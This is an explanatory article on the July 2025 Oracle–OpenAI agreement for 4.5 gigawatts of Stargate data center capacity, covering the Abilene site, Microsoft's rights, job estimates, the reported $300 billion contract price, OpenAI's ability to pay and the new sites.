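# The July 2025 Oracle–OpenAI agreement for 4.5 gigawatts of additional Stargate data center capacity

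## Stargate, Oracle and the Abilene site before the agreement

On 22 July 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it and Oracle would develop 4.5 gigawatts of additional data center capacity in the United States. Oracle is best known for its databases, but it also runs a cloud business, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), which rents computing power to OpenAI and other companies. The new capacity is part of Stargate, the name OpenAI uses for most of its data center projects. OpenAI wrote in the announcement, *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), that the 4.5 gigawatts were in addition to a first site already under construction in Abilene, Texas, and that the company now expected to exceed the $500 billion it had pledged for Stargate in January.

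The pledge and the Texas site both predate the agreement, and they had less to do with each other than the shared name suggests.

### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt is one billion watts. A data center's capacity in gigawatts is the most electrical power the site can draw at any moment, though its actual use may be lower. The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity consumption in U.S. homes varies by region and type of home*. That is an average of about 1.2 kilowatts, so one gigawatt drawn around the clock would supply about 830,000 homes.

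AI companies measure data centers by power because electricity limits how much they can build and where. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, calls power their most important metric in its guide *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, sells its GB200 generation in racks a little over two meters tall, each holding 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do AI's arithmetic). One rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a non-AI data center. A company can announce gigawatts of capacity years before it knows exactly which chips it will install, because once it has secured the electricity, it can use whichever chips are current when the building is ready.

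A capacity figure in gigawatts may cover a whole campus, including cooling, or only the computers. Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts covers the campus; Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the computers in all eight buildings at 824 megawatts, about two thirds of that. Power alone also doesn't determine how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's 824 megawatts provide computing equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit. According to Epoch AI, a neighboring campus that was once planned for OpenAI and Oracle but has since been acquired by Microsoft should reach 1.48 million with only 672 megawatts, because it will use a later generation of chips. That is about 1.8 times as much computing per watt as at Abilene.

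### The announcement of 21 January 2025

OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, published the original Stargate pledge on the day President Trump presented it at the White House. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as "a new company which intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and adds that it would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, were to supply the first equity. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. Oracle was also named as a technology partner, alongside Microsoft, Nvidia, the chip designer Arm and OpenAI.

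The text of the January announcement, which SoftBank also posted as *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), contains no figure in gigawatts. Yet OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that the January commitment had been to invest $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure". Someone may well have used the ten-gigawatt figure in January outside the written text, and Gardizy (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*, also attaches it to the original promise. But the written pledge was in dollars, and counting gigawatts can test it only if the price of a gigawatt is known.

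It was less clear who would supply the money. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told colleagues the next day that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion and that OpenAI would in effect hold 40 percent of the company. His remarks implied the same share for SoftBank. Data Center Dynamics, summarizing that report, said Oracle and MGX were expected to contribute a combined $7 billion. The four contributions total $45 billion, which left $55 billion of the first $100 billion and all of the following $400 billion still to be raised.

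Much of the rest was to be debt raised by SoftBank, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), and the later $400 billion would come from current investors, new investors and lenders. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, said that week that Stargate did not have the money. The reported figures partly supported him, since named investors accounted for less than half of even the "immediate" sum. OpenAI's own share would also be hard to fund, because the company had raised only about $20 billion in its history, part of it as credit for cloud services, according to Data Center Dynamics.

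The company described in the announcement never became the builder of the data centers. Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in July 2025 the company had yet to close a deal for a single data center. Gardizy found that it had no staff by February 2026. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which summarizes Gardizy's reporting, attributes the failure to arguments among the three main partners over responsibilities and structure. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects by a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI returned to Oracle and SoftBank and dealt with each separately.

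These accounts come from unnamed people, but Oracle's executives said something similar in public in June 2025. OpenAI kept using the Stargate name after the plan ended, and by July was calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", a label broad enough to cover deals that didn't involve the Stargate company.

### Microsoft's first claim on OpenAI's business

OpenAI could not always buy from Oracle directly. Axios noted that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had been its exclusive provider of data infrastructure since 2019. When OpenAI first used Oracle's cloud, in June 2024, it did so through Microsoft, and Oracle (2024) presented the arrangement as an extension of Microsoft's Azure cloud onto Oracle's machines. The Decoder reported that OpenAI clarified it would use Oracle's machines for inference (running finished models to answer users) and "other needs", while all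 pre-training of its most advanced models would stay on supercomputers built with Microsoft.

On the day of the Stargate announcement, Microsoft (2025) stated that its exclusivity on new capacity would become a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply new capacity and could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's building additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". Seven months earlier, that work had stayed with Microsoft.

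Microsoft kept most of its other rights under the contract, which ran to 2030. These included the use of OpenAI's technology in its own products, a share of revenue, and Azure's exclusivity on the API that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy from Azure. The right of first refusal lasted about nine months, until October 2025, when OpenAI announced that Microsoft had given it up and that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The July agreement with Oracle fell within that period, so Microsoft presumably had the chance to supply the 4.5 gigawatts and declined.

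### How Abilene works

The Abilene site predates the Stargate announcement. In July 2024 Crusoe (2024), a data center developer, announced that it would develop and own a data center there on the energy company Lancium's campus. Construction of the first two buildings, totaling a little over 200 megawatts, had begun the month before. In March 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced that it had started on six more, bringing the total to eight buildings, about 4 million square feet and 1.2 gigawatts. It expected to energize the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and to complete the other six in mid-2026.

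The Abilene project involves three parties, in an arrangement that became the pattern for later projects. The first is the developer. Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and a smaller investment firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure, formed a $15 billion joint venture to fund and construct the buildings, as Crusoe (2025) announced in May. JPMorgan supplied most of the debt in two loans, according to Financial Times reporting cited in DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*. Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts the debt at $9.6 billion and the equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl at about $5 billion.

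Oracle leases the finished site, for a reported 15 years, and fills it with computers it buys. Describing Oracle's general practice to analysts in June 2025, chief executive Safra Catz said that building partners "charge us rent once they've finished constructing things" and that Oracle's own capital spending goes overwhelmingly on equipment. OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle and owns neither the buildings nor the chips.

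The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility* reported that the Stargate company had no financial involvement in Abilene. Bisnow reported that SoftBank, which holds the Stargate trademark, was not involved either. Oracle bears most of the financial risk because it owes rent to the developer and must pay Nvidia for the chips, but recovers the money only as OpenAI pays for computing.

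The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 GB200 chips for the site. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, the newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. The chip count matches Crusoe's plan for up to 50,000 in each of eight buildings.

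The 400,000 chips are very probably single GPUs, although sources described them differently. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) described each GB200 as two GPUs joined to a central processor, which would mean 800,000 GPUs at Abilene. Crusoe's press release used the name of the entire 72-GPU rack. Epoch AI puts the power for the computers in each building at 103 megawatts. Fifty thousand GB200s per building would fill about 1,390 racks and need at least 139 megawatts, whereas 50,000 single GPUs would fill about 700 racks and fit within 103 megawatts.

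The reported $40 billion is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion for the whole completed campus, including buildings. Either the $40 billion covers more than the chips for Abilene, or one of the two figures is substantially wrong.

### What was running by July 2025

OpenAI wrote on 22 July that "parts of the facility are now up and running". Oracle had begun delivering the first GB200 racks in June, and OpenAI had recently started early training and inference work on them. OpenAI did not say how many megawatts were running.

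Satellite images and building filings suggest that in July OpenAI was using only part of one of Abilene's eight buildings, which means less than roughly 103 of an eventual 824 megawatts. By Epoch AI's reading, the first building looked close to finished on 28 June and had its cooling equipment in place, but the interior work was not due for completion until September. The second building still had trucks and construction equipment around it, and the large substation for the rest of the campus was incomplete. Epoch AI dates full operation of the first building to about 26 September 2025. Crusoe had aimed to energize the first two buildings in the first half of the year, but a building can have power well before it has many working chips.

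### Oracle's books in June 2025

Little of this had appeared in Oracle's accounts. The company's remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted revenue it has not yet earned, stood at $130 billion in March 2025, not including Stargate, according to Fortune (2025). By the end of May they were $138 billion. OCI brought in $10.2 billion of Oracle's $57.4 billion total revenue in the fiscal year that ended that month.

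On the earnings call of 11 June, analysts asked Catz whether Stargate explained Oracle's forecast that its contracted revenue would more than double within a year. "Stargate is not formed yet," Catz answered, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025). Oracle already had business with OpenAI, but it was still small compared with everything else. Catz expected capital spending of more than $25 billion in the new fiscal year and said this figure might prove too low. Two thirds of the reported $40 billion in chips for Abilene would exceed $25 billion if payment fell due that year. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, added that the forecast for contracted revenue was also too low if Stargate turned out to be everything its backers had advertised. Doubling contracted revenue already required at least $138 billion in new contracts, and Abilene was the only large site Oracle was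 then equipping for OpenAI.

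## What OpenAI announced on 22 July 2025

Six weeks after Catz told analysts that Stargate was not formed yet, OpenAI announced that it and Oracle had "entered an agreement to develop" 4.5 gigawatts of additional capacity in the United States. Including Abilene, OpenAI said it now had over 5 gigawatts "under development", which would run over 2 million chips. It estimated that the new capacity would create over 100,000 jobs and said it expected to exceed the commitment it had made in January. According to Neowin's *OpenAI expands partnership with Oracle* (2025), Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI had "signed a deal" and that, although it was easy to throw numbers around, this was a "gigantic" project.

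OpenAI gave no price, named no new site, set no opening date and did not say who would finance the construction. The reported price of more than $30 billion a year came from anonymous press sources. OpenAI also did not explain what it meant by "develop". Bisnow wrote that OpenAI would rent the capacity, which matches the arrangement at Abilene. "Under development" was also vague, since it covered both a building with working chips and several gigawatts that had no announced location. In September, OpenAI (2025) described the agreement as being for "up to 4.5 gigawatts", so the July figure was probably a ceiling.

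### Where the 4.5 gigawatts would go

OpenAI counted the 4.5 gigawatts in addition to Abilene, and most of it was always going to be elsewhere. Some coverage nevertheless placed the new capacity at Abilene. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas*, reported the 4.5 gigawatts and then wrote that "the data center" had taken root in Abilene. The mistake was easy to make because Altman illustrated his message with photographs of that site.

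Abilene might have received a small part of the 4.5 gigawatts. McKay wrote in *OpenAI Signs 4.5GW Datacenter Capacity Partnership with Oracle* that the campus could grow from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts and that the companies were also considering other sites in Texas and seven more states. That expansion would have supplied less than a fifth of the total. By September the companies were discussing only a "potential" 600 megawatts near Abilene, or about 13 percent.

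### Five gigawatts and two million chips

The capacity claim is simple to check. Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts plus 4.5 makes 5.7, hence "over 5".

Two million chips would have 2.5 kilowatts each if they shared 5 gigawatts, or about 2.9 kilowatts each if they shared 5.7. Abilene has 1.2 gigawatts for 400,000 chips, or 3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 5.7 gigawatts would run 1.9 million chips, so OpenAI seems to have assumed that the new sites would need slightly less power per chip.

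These figures are well above what a chip uses. A GB200-generation GPU draws at most about 1.2 kilowatts. A full rack draws 1.4 kilowatts or more per GPU because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and network switches. Epoch AI's figure of 824 megawatts for all of Abilene's computers is about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, enough to include storage and the network between racks. The rest of the 3 kilowatts goes to cooling, electrical losses and spare capacity. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, describe how electricity passes through switchgear, backup supplies and distribution units before it reaches a computer, while the cooling systems also draw power.

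The "over 2 million chips" are very probably single GPUs, as at Abilene. OpenAI did not say which generation it would install at the new sites, so it is hard to tell from the count how much computing power those sites would provide.

### The estimate of 100,000 jobs

OpenAI's total of over 100,000 jobs combines permanent jobs at the data centers, short-term construction work, and indirect jobs in manufacturing and local services. OpenAI did not publish its method or say how many jobs fell into each group or how long a job had to last to count. An electrician who works for eight months at each of two sites might therefore count as two jobs, twice as many as a technician who stays for twenty years.

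The estimate is also high compared with earlier claims. Bloomberg (2025) reported that in January President Trump said all of Stargate would create over 100,000 American jobs, while OpenAI said "hundreds of thousands". In July OpenAI used the president's figure for just 4.5 of Stargate's 10 gigawatts. In a November 2024 policy proposal, also described by Bloomberg, OpenAI estimated that a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas would create or support more than 44,000 jobs in the state, 14,000 of them in construction. That is about 8,800 jobs per gigawatt, compared with about 22,000 in the July estimate. Jobs at suppliers in other states could explain some of the difference, but OpenAI has not published enough to show how much.

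Figures for individual sites are more useful. Bloomberg saw Abilene's tax agreements, which set a minimum number of jobs in return for an 85 percent discount on city property tax. The trade publication Construction Owners reported a later forecast for Abilene. Oracle (2025) listed jobs by site in a fact sheet for the September announcement. OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) gave a breakdown for a 1-gigawatt campus that it is building with Oracle and others.

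| Site | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs on site | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, minimum under the tax agreements | none given | 57 | Bloomberg |
| Abilene, forecast of January 2026 | about 6,000 | about 300 | Construction Owners |
| Abilene with the nearby expansion | more than 6,400 | nearly 1,700 | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | more than 5,000, including operations | more than 1,600 | Oracle |
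| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | more than 2,500 | more than 1,500 | Oracle |
| Saline, Michigan | more than 2,500 | 450 | OpenAI |

The 57 jobs are a legal minimum, and those involved expected more. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development body, anticipated at least 50 jobs per building, or at least 400 across eight buildings, which is close to the forecast of 300. Oracle's figure of nearly 1,700 is much harder to explain. The possible expansion would increase capacity by half, which might raise 400 jobs to 600. Perhaps Oracle included contractors such as guards and maintenance crews, but it did not specify which jobs it counted. For comparison, Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centers, according to an April 2024 company report cited by Bloomberg.

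Even by Oracle's figures, permanent jobs make up a small part of the 100,000. The permanent jobs in its fact sheet for the Texas and New Mexico sites total about 4,800, including those at Abilene's original eight buildings, which are not part of the 4.5 gigawatts. A fourth site of similar size would bring the total to about 6,400.

Actual hiring has only begun. D'Ammassa (2026) reported in *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa* that the state was spending over $3 million to support 95 hires at the Doña Ana County site, or about $32,000 per hire. The number of hires should grow, since the site was still under construction.

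Construction accounts for much more. In September OpenAI expected over 25,000 onsite jobs from Oracle's new sites and the possible Abilene expansion, plus "tens of thousands" elsewhere in the country. Reaching the July estimate of 100,000 from 25,000 onsite jobs would require three jobs elsewhere for each one on site. The Michigan breakdown has fewer than one, with 2,950 construction and permanent jobs on site, 1,500 "county-wide" jobs and 1,000 indirect ones. Multiplying the Michigan total by 4.5 gives about 24,500 jobs, a quarter of the July estimate. The Michigan count may leave out factories in other states, but those factories would have to supply most of the missing 75,000.

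### What economists have found

Studies of existing data centers find modest local gains. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* compared employment in Texas counties before and after data centers opened with employment in counties that had none. The one reliable increase was about 195 jobs in nonresidential construction for each new data center. Hicks found no effect distinguishable from zero on data processing or other information jobs.

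Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes work by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, who compared places that received data centers with places where companies had announced one and then canceled it. This comparison is better than most because companies tend to choose counties that are already growing. After a first large data center opened, employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over a decade, but from a small base, so the gain in a typical county was roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change.

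Neither study can disprove OpenAI's national estimate. Most of the data centers they cover are far smaller than a gigawatt campus, and local employment figures exclude workers who build turbines in other states. There is a reasonable case for counting workers who make equipment for data centers, since electrical and mechanical systems account for 53 percent of construction costs, according to an industry figure that Alvarez and colleagues cite.

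Their own study also provides evidence of wider effects within a county. To separate the effect of data centers from the advantages of the places that attract them, they used each county's distance from older fiber-optic routes and its share of the urban college population in 1980, combined with the growth of data centers abroad. They found that data centers raised total employment, the number of businesses and incomes between 1995 and 2020. The effect was strongest in the short run for construction and lasted longer for data processing. Their data end before the current wave of AI construction.

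In *Mid-Sized and Mighty* (2026), an interview that Oracle published, Misty Mayo, who heads Abilene's development corporation, said that the city's hotels were full and that a friend with a small taxi service had rented six more cars. Mayo did not give a number of jobs.

The main objection is that estimates of indirect jobs usually measure gross rather than net employment. Hicks points out that standard multiplier models count every new position as an extra job for the region, even if the person who fills it leaves another employer. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that models that allow for this typically find smaller effects. In November 2026, Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that electricians in Abilene were leaving for sites that paid at least triple. The electricians gain, but if their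 former employers can't replace them, a gross count misses the lost jobs.

### Progress toward $500 billion

OpenAI presented the agreement as significant progress toward investing $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of data center capacity. According to McKay, Altman said OpenAI planned to "significantly expand the ambitions of Stargate" beyond that sum.

OpenAI could now cite 5.7 gigawatts of capacity, or 57 percent of its 10-gigawatt target. The equivalent share in dollars can't be calculated, because OpenAI gave no price and its statements imply different costs per gigawatt. Spending $500 billion on 10 gigawatts means $50 billion per gigawatt. But OpenAI had also said that $100 billion roughly equated to 5 gigawatts, or $20 billion per gigawatt, according to the Wall Street Journal's *SoftBank and OpenAI's $500 Billion AI Project Struggles to Get Off Ground* (2025). Epoch AI's cost estimate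 for Abilene is between the two, at about $26 billion per gigawatt. At these rates, 5.7 gigawatts could cost from $114 billion to $285 billion.

OpenAI's looser use of the Stargate name also changed what counted as part of Stargate. The "platform" described in July included OpenAI's data center partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. It also included foreign investment in American infrastructure through OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's program of partnerships with governments. Microsoft would continue to provide cloud services, "including through Stargate", so part of its business with OpenAI also came under the name. Under this definition, nearly any large data center contract that OpenAI signed in the United States could count toward the target.

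The original venture was doing much worse. On 21 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement, the Journal reported that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about important terms, including where to build, according to people familiar with the matter. The partners now aimed to build one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio, instead of deploying $100 billion at once. Meanwhile, Altman had signed deals with other companies for nearly as much capacity as Stargate had promised for 2025.

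SoftBank and OpenAI told the Journal in a joint statement that they were advancing projects in several states and "moving at hyperscale and speed". In the July post, OpenAI added that its work with SoftBank had "strong momentum" and that they were "moving quickly on site assessments". Neowin overstated the reply when it wrote that OpenAI had debunked the reports of trouble. OpenAI named no site or completed deal, and it had not yet started building on the sites it was still assessing.

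On 7 August, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, conceded for the first time that Stargate was taking longer than expected, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Concedes Stargate Project With OpenAI Needs More Time* (2025). On a call with investors that day, he blamed slow site selection, the number of parties involved and the need to reconcile SoftBank's list of possible sites with OpenAI's. SoftBank Group's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025) puts the company's initial investment up to then, mainly in Stargate, at 96.3 billion yen (about $650 million). Goto called the sum relatively small. It was about 3 percent of the $19 billion that Altman had reportedly told colleagues SoftBank would commit.

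Investors on the call also asked whether the Oracle agreement was part of Stargate. Goto first said that SoftBank viewed separate business between Oracle and OpenAI as "distinct from Stargate". When asked later about the 4.5 gigawatts, he said that SoftBank had not yet decided whether deals that did not involve SoftBank fell within the Stargate framework. McKay had written that the contract would run through the joint venture, but this is hard to reconcile with Goto's answers and with the Journal's report that SoftBank had no part in the deal.

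The July agreement counts toward OpenAI's goal of 10 gigawatts, but not toward the joint venture's promise to invest $500 billion. Under the January pledge, that money would be invested by a new company, funded by its partners and led by SoftBank and OpenAI. A contract under which OpenAI rents computers from Oracle is not an investment by that company. There is still an argument for counting the agreement, since Oracle was one of the original investors and it matters little which company signs the lease if the aim was to get AI data centers built for OpenAI in the United States.

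SoftBank accepted the broader count in a joint announcement on 23 September. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025) included the Oracle agreement and the CoreWeave projects in a total of nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion. In January the partners had promised to invest the full amount over four years. They now said they were on course to "secure" that commitment by the end of 2025, which required only signed agreements.

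## The contract price and the first sites, June to October 2025

OpenAI did not give the contract price in July, but Oracle had partly disclosed it three weeks earlier in a filing that did not mention OpenAI. In that filing, on 30 June 2025, Catz said Oracle had signed several large cloud contracts, one of which would bring in "more than $30 billion in annual revenue starting in FY28". SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the filing and suggested that OpenAI was the most likely customer. Oracle's shares rose almost 9 percent at one point that day and closed up 4 percent.

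Later accounts disagree about whether the revenue starts in fiscal 2027 or fiscal 2028. Catz wrote fiscal 2028, which for Oracle runs from June 2027 to May 2028. The confusion probably comes from press reports that the contract begins in 2027. According to Fierce Network's *Oracle's massive OpenAI deal raises equally big questions*, a 2027 start coincides with the beginning of Oracle's fiscal 2028.

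### How the reported price grew

On 2 July Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI would rent about 4.5 gigawatts from Oracle. One source said this agreement made up "at least part of" the $30 billion contract, according to the South China Morning Post's version of the report, *OpenAI to rent more computing power from Oracle data centres*. The Financial Times reported similar information, and w.media's *OpenAI to rent 4.5 GW of data center power from Oracle* (2025) combined the two reports into a single deal worth about $30 billion a year. Oracle's shares rose another 5 percent that day, to $229.98, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to lease massive 45GW computing infrastructure from Oracle*.

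The Wall Street Journal also named OpenAI as the customer on 21 July. OpenAI announced the 4.5 gigawatts the next day but gave no price, so ETCentric's headline, *OpenAI and Oracle Confirm $30B Annual Data Center Contract*, overstates what OpenAI confirmed.

On 9 September Oracle (2025) reported that its backlog of contracted revenue had reached $455 billion, up from $138 billion at the end of May. Catz said Oracle had signed four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three customers during the quarter, but again did not name the customers. The next day the Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*, the contract covered 4.5 gigawatts and accounted for most of the $317 billion increase in Oracle's backlog.

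TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion* reports that Oracle's shares rose more than 40 percent during the day, while TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $300B cloud computing deal with Oracle, triggering 36% stock surge* (2025) puts the rise at 36 percent. In *OpenAI's Spending Spree is Reordering the Cloud Market*, Efrati was puzzled by the size of the jump, since the 4.5-gigawatt deal had been public for two months and investors might already have accounted for it. But in July investors knew only the capacity and a price of $30 billion a year, and the September figures implied twice that price.

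Reports conflicted on whether either company had confirmed the new price. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it on 10 September, while National Technology News' *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300bn cloud deal as scale and risk climb* reported that neither company had. OpenAI settled the question on 23 September, when it described the July agreement as a partnership that "exceeds $300 billion" over "the next five years".

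That wording is looser than the Journal's. A "partnership" might include Abilene, and "the next five years" would end in September 2030, little more than three years after the revenue starts. On that schedule, OpenAI would have to pay more than $90 billion a year for the 4.5 gigawatts, but Oracle forecast $73 billion in revenue for its entire cloud infrastructure business in fiscal 2028. The Journal's version, in which the five years begin in 2027, is more plausible.

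### Two prices for the same capacity

A price of $30 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts is about $6.7 billion per gigawatt per year. The later price of $300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year, or about $13.3 billion per gigawatt.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI would pay for only part of the capacity in fiscal 2028 and for more of it each year after that, as Oracle opens the new buildings one after another. If OpenAI paid $30 billion in the first year, it would have to pay an average of $67.5 billion a year over the other four to reach $300 billion.

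Oracle's forecast supports this, although Oracle did not divide it by customer. Catz expected cloud infrastructure revenue of $18 billion in fiscal 2026, then $32 billion, $73 billion, $114 billion and $144 billion in the following years, and said that customers had already contracted for most of it. If OpenAI paid a flat $60 billion a year from June 2027, Oracle would have only $13 billion left in fiscal 2028 from Abilene and every other customer, less than the $18 billion forecast for the whole business in fiscal 2026. If OpenAI paid $30 billion that year, the remainder would be a more reasonable $43 billion.

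Outside estimates of the payment timing vary. Capacity, a trade publication, treats the contract as a flat $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031. The venture investor Tunguz assumes $60 billion a year for five years "plus ramp-up", spread over 2027 to 2032, but five years at that rate already add up to the contract's $300 billion, which leaves nothing for the ramp-up. Neither cites a payment schedule, and the companies haven't published one.

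A partial first year would also fit the numbers. If a $60 billion-a-year contract began in December 2027, Oracle would receive $30 billion before its fiscal year ended. This explanation has no source, and it would require Oracle to switch on all 4.5 gigawatts at about the same time.

Or the contract may have grown over the summer. Oracle signed four contracts with three customers, so one customer signed twice, and it could have been OpenAI. But nobody has reported that it was, and the press gave the same 4.5 gigawatts for both prices.

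Whatever the schedule, the contract is unlikely to total only $150 billion (five years at $30 billion a year), because Oracle's other new contracts would then have had to add about $167 billion to its backlog, more than the entire backlog in May.

The figure of $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year is probably a minimum. In September, OpenAI said the price "exceeds" $300 billion and gave the capacity as "up to 4.5" gigawatts, having earlier said "4.5 gigawatts". At 4 gigawatts, $300 billion would work out to $15 billion per gigawatt per year. OpenAI did not say whether it would pay less if Oracle delivered less capacity.

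### What it costs to build a gigawatt

The $300 billion is what OpenAI pays to use the computers, whereas the January pledge was for building the data centers. At the pledge's rate of $50 billion per gigawatt, 4.5 gigawatts would require $225 billion of investment.

Adding the two figures to value the agreement at $525 billion would count each chip twice, once when Oracle buys it and again when OpenAI pays to use it.

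Estimates of the construction cost have moved toward the pledge's rate. In late 2025 the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of capacity using Nvidia's GB200 racks would cost about $35 billion, while Nvidia's own estimate was $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably basing its figure on later, more expensive chips. In 2026 Young Liu, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, estimated up to $47 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows GB200 at Oracle's next sites. At $47 billion per gigawatt, the 4.5 gigawatts would cost about $212 billion.

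Nearly all of the difference between Bernstein's figure and Liu's is in the cost of computing hardware. Bernstein split its cost per rack into $3.4 million for hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure, so the infrastructure comes to about $15 billion per gigawatt. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Liu's estimate includes 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. The racks total $32 billion, which also leaves about $15 billion for everything else.

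These costs are another reason to doubt that $30 billion a year was the full price. At that price, Oracle would receive $33 billion per gigawatt over five years, barely enough to buy the Vera Rubin racks, with almost nothing left for building leases or electricity, which Wccftech puts at $1.3 billion a year. At the higher price, Oracle would receive $67 billion per gigawatt. Construction and five years of electricity would take about $54 billion of that, leaving $13 billion for interest, staff, repairs and profit. Oracle's real costs will differ because it rents the buildings instead of paying for them at the start. If its leases run for 15 years, as the one at Abilene reportedly does, it will owe rent for a decade after OpenAI's five-year term ends.

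### Doubts about whether OpenAI could pay

The contract price averaged $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57.4 billion in fiscal 2025 and nearly six times its cloud infrastructure revenue.

The gap was wider still for OpenAI, whose 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The average annual payment to Oracle is 4.6 times that. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had told investors in 2024 that it did not expect a profit until 2029 and might lose as much as $44 billion before then. Its operating loss in 2025 alone was $20.92 billion, according to leaked figures in The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026).

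The contract revived talk of an AI bubble within days (Nolan, 2025, *Why OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the 'AI bubble'*). An analyst at J. Gold Associates told Fierce Network that investors seemed willing "to almost write OpenAI a blank check", provided that the market and the funders did not collapse. In November, Fortune (2025) cited an analysis in which HSBC concluded that OpenAI would need to find another $207 billion even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030.

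OpenAI's revenue had more than tripled in 2025, from $3.7 billion, and the large payments to Oracle were not due to begin until 2027. But revenue would have to keep growing at that pace for some time before OpenAI could cover Oracle's bill from sales, and it had several other suppliers to pay.

The companies replied mainly by showing what they had built. On 23 September, Altman and Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's new co-chief executive, took journalists through halls at Abilene that held tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. Fortune described them as pushing back against critics of Stargate's progress. The tour was a fair answer to doubts about construction, but OpenAI's written announcement that day included nothing about how the company would pay.

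Oracle responded by citing its backlog, the revenue its customers had contracted to pay. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because its value depends on the customers' ability to pay. If the September total included the whole $300 billion, OpenAI accounted for about two thirds of the backlog. Oracle reported that the backlog had grown to $523 billion by the end of November, with new commitments from Meta, Nvidia and others, but on the same assumption OpenAI's share would still have been about 57 percent.

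### The sites

In early July, according to The Standard, Oracle was considering Michigan, Wisconsin and Wyoming for new sites, and OpenAI was looking at New Mexico, Georgia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. OpenAI later wrote that it, Oracle and SoftBank had reviewed over 300 proposals from more than 30 states.

On 23 September the companies named Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico and an unspecified place in the Midwest as the new Oracle sites. They also mentioned a possible expansion near Abilene. On 22 October OpenAI said the Midwest site would be in Wisconsin, and at the end of the month it announced a campus in Saline, Michigan.

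| Site | Developer | Planned size | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage Data Centers, VoltaGrid | 10 buildings, 700 acres | "gigawatt-scale" |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure, Orion Digital Infrastructure | 4 buildings, 1,400 acres | not given in September |
| Wisconsin | Vantage Data Centers | not given in September | not given in September |
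| Saline, Michigan | Related Digital | not given in September | 1 GW |
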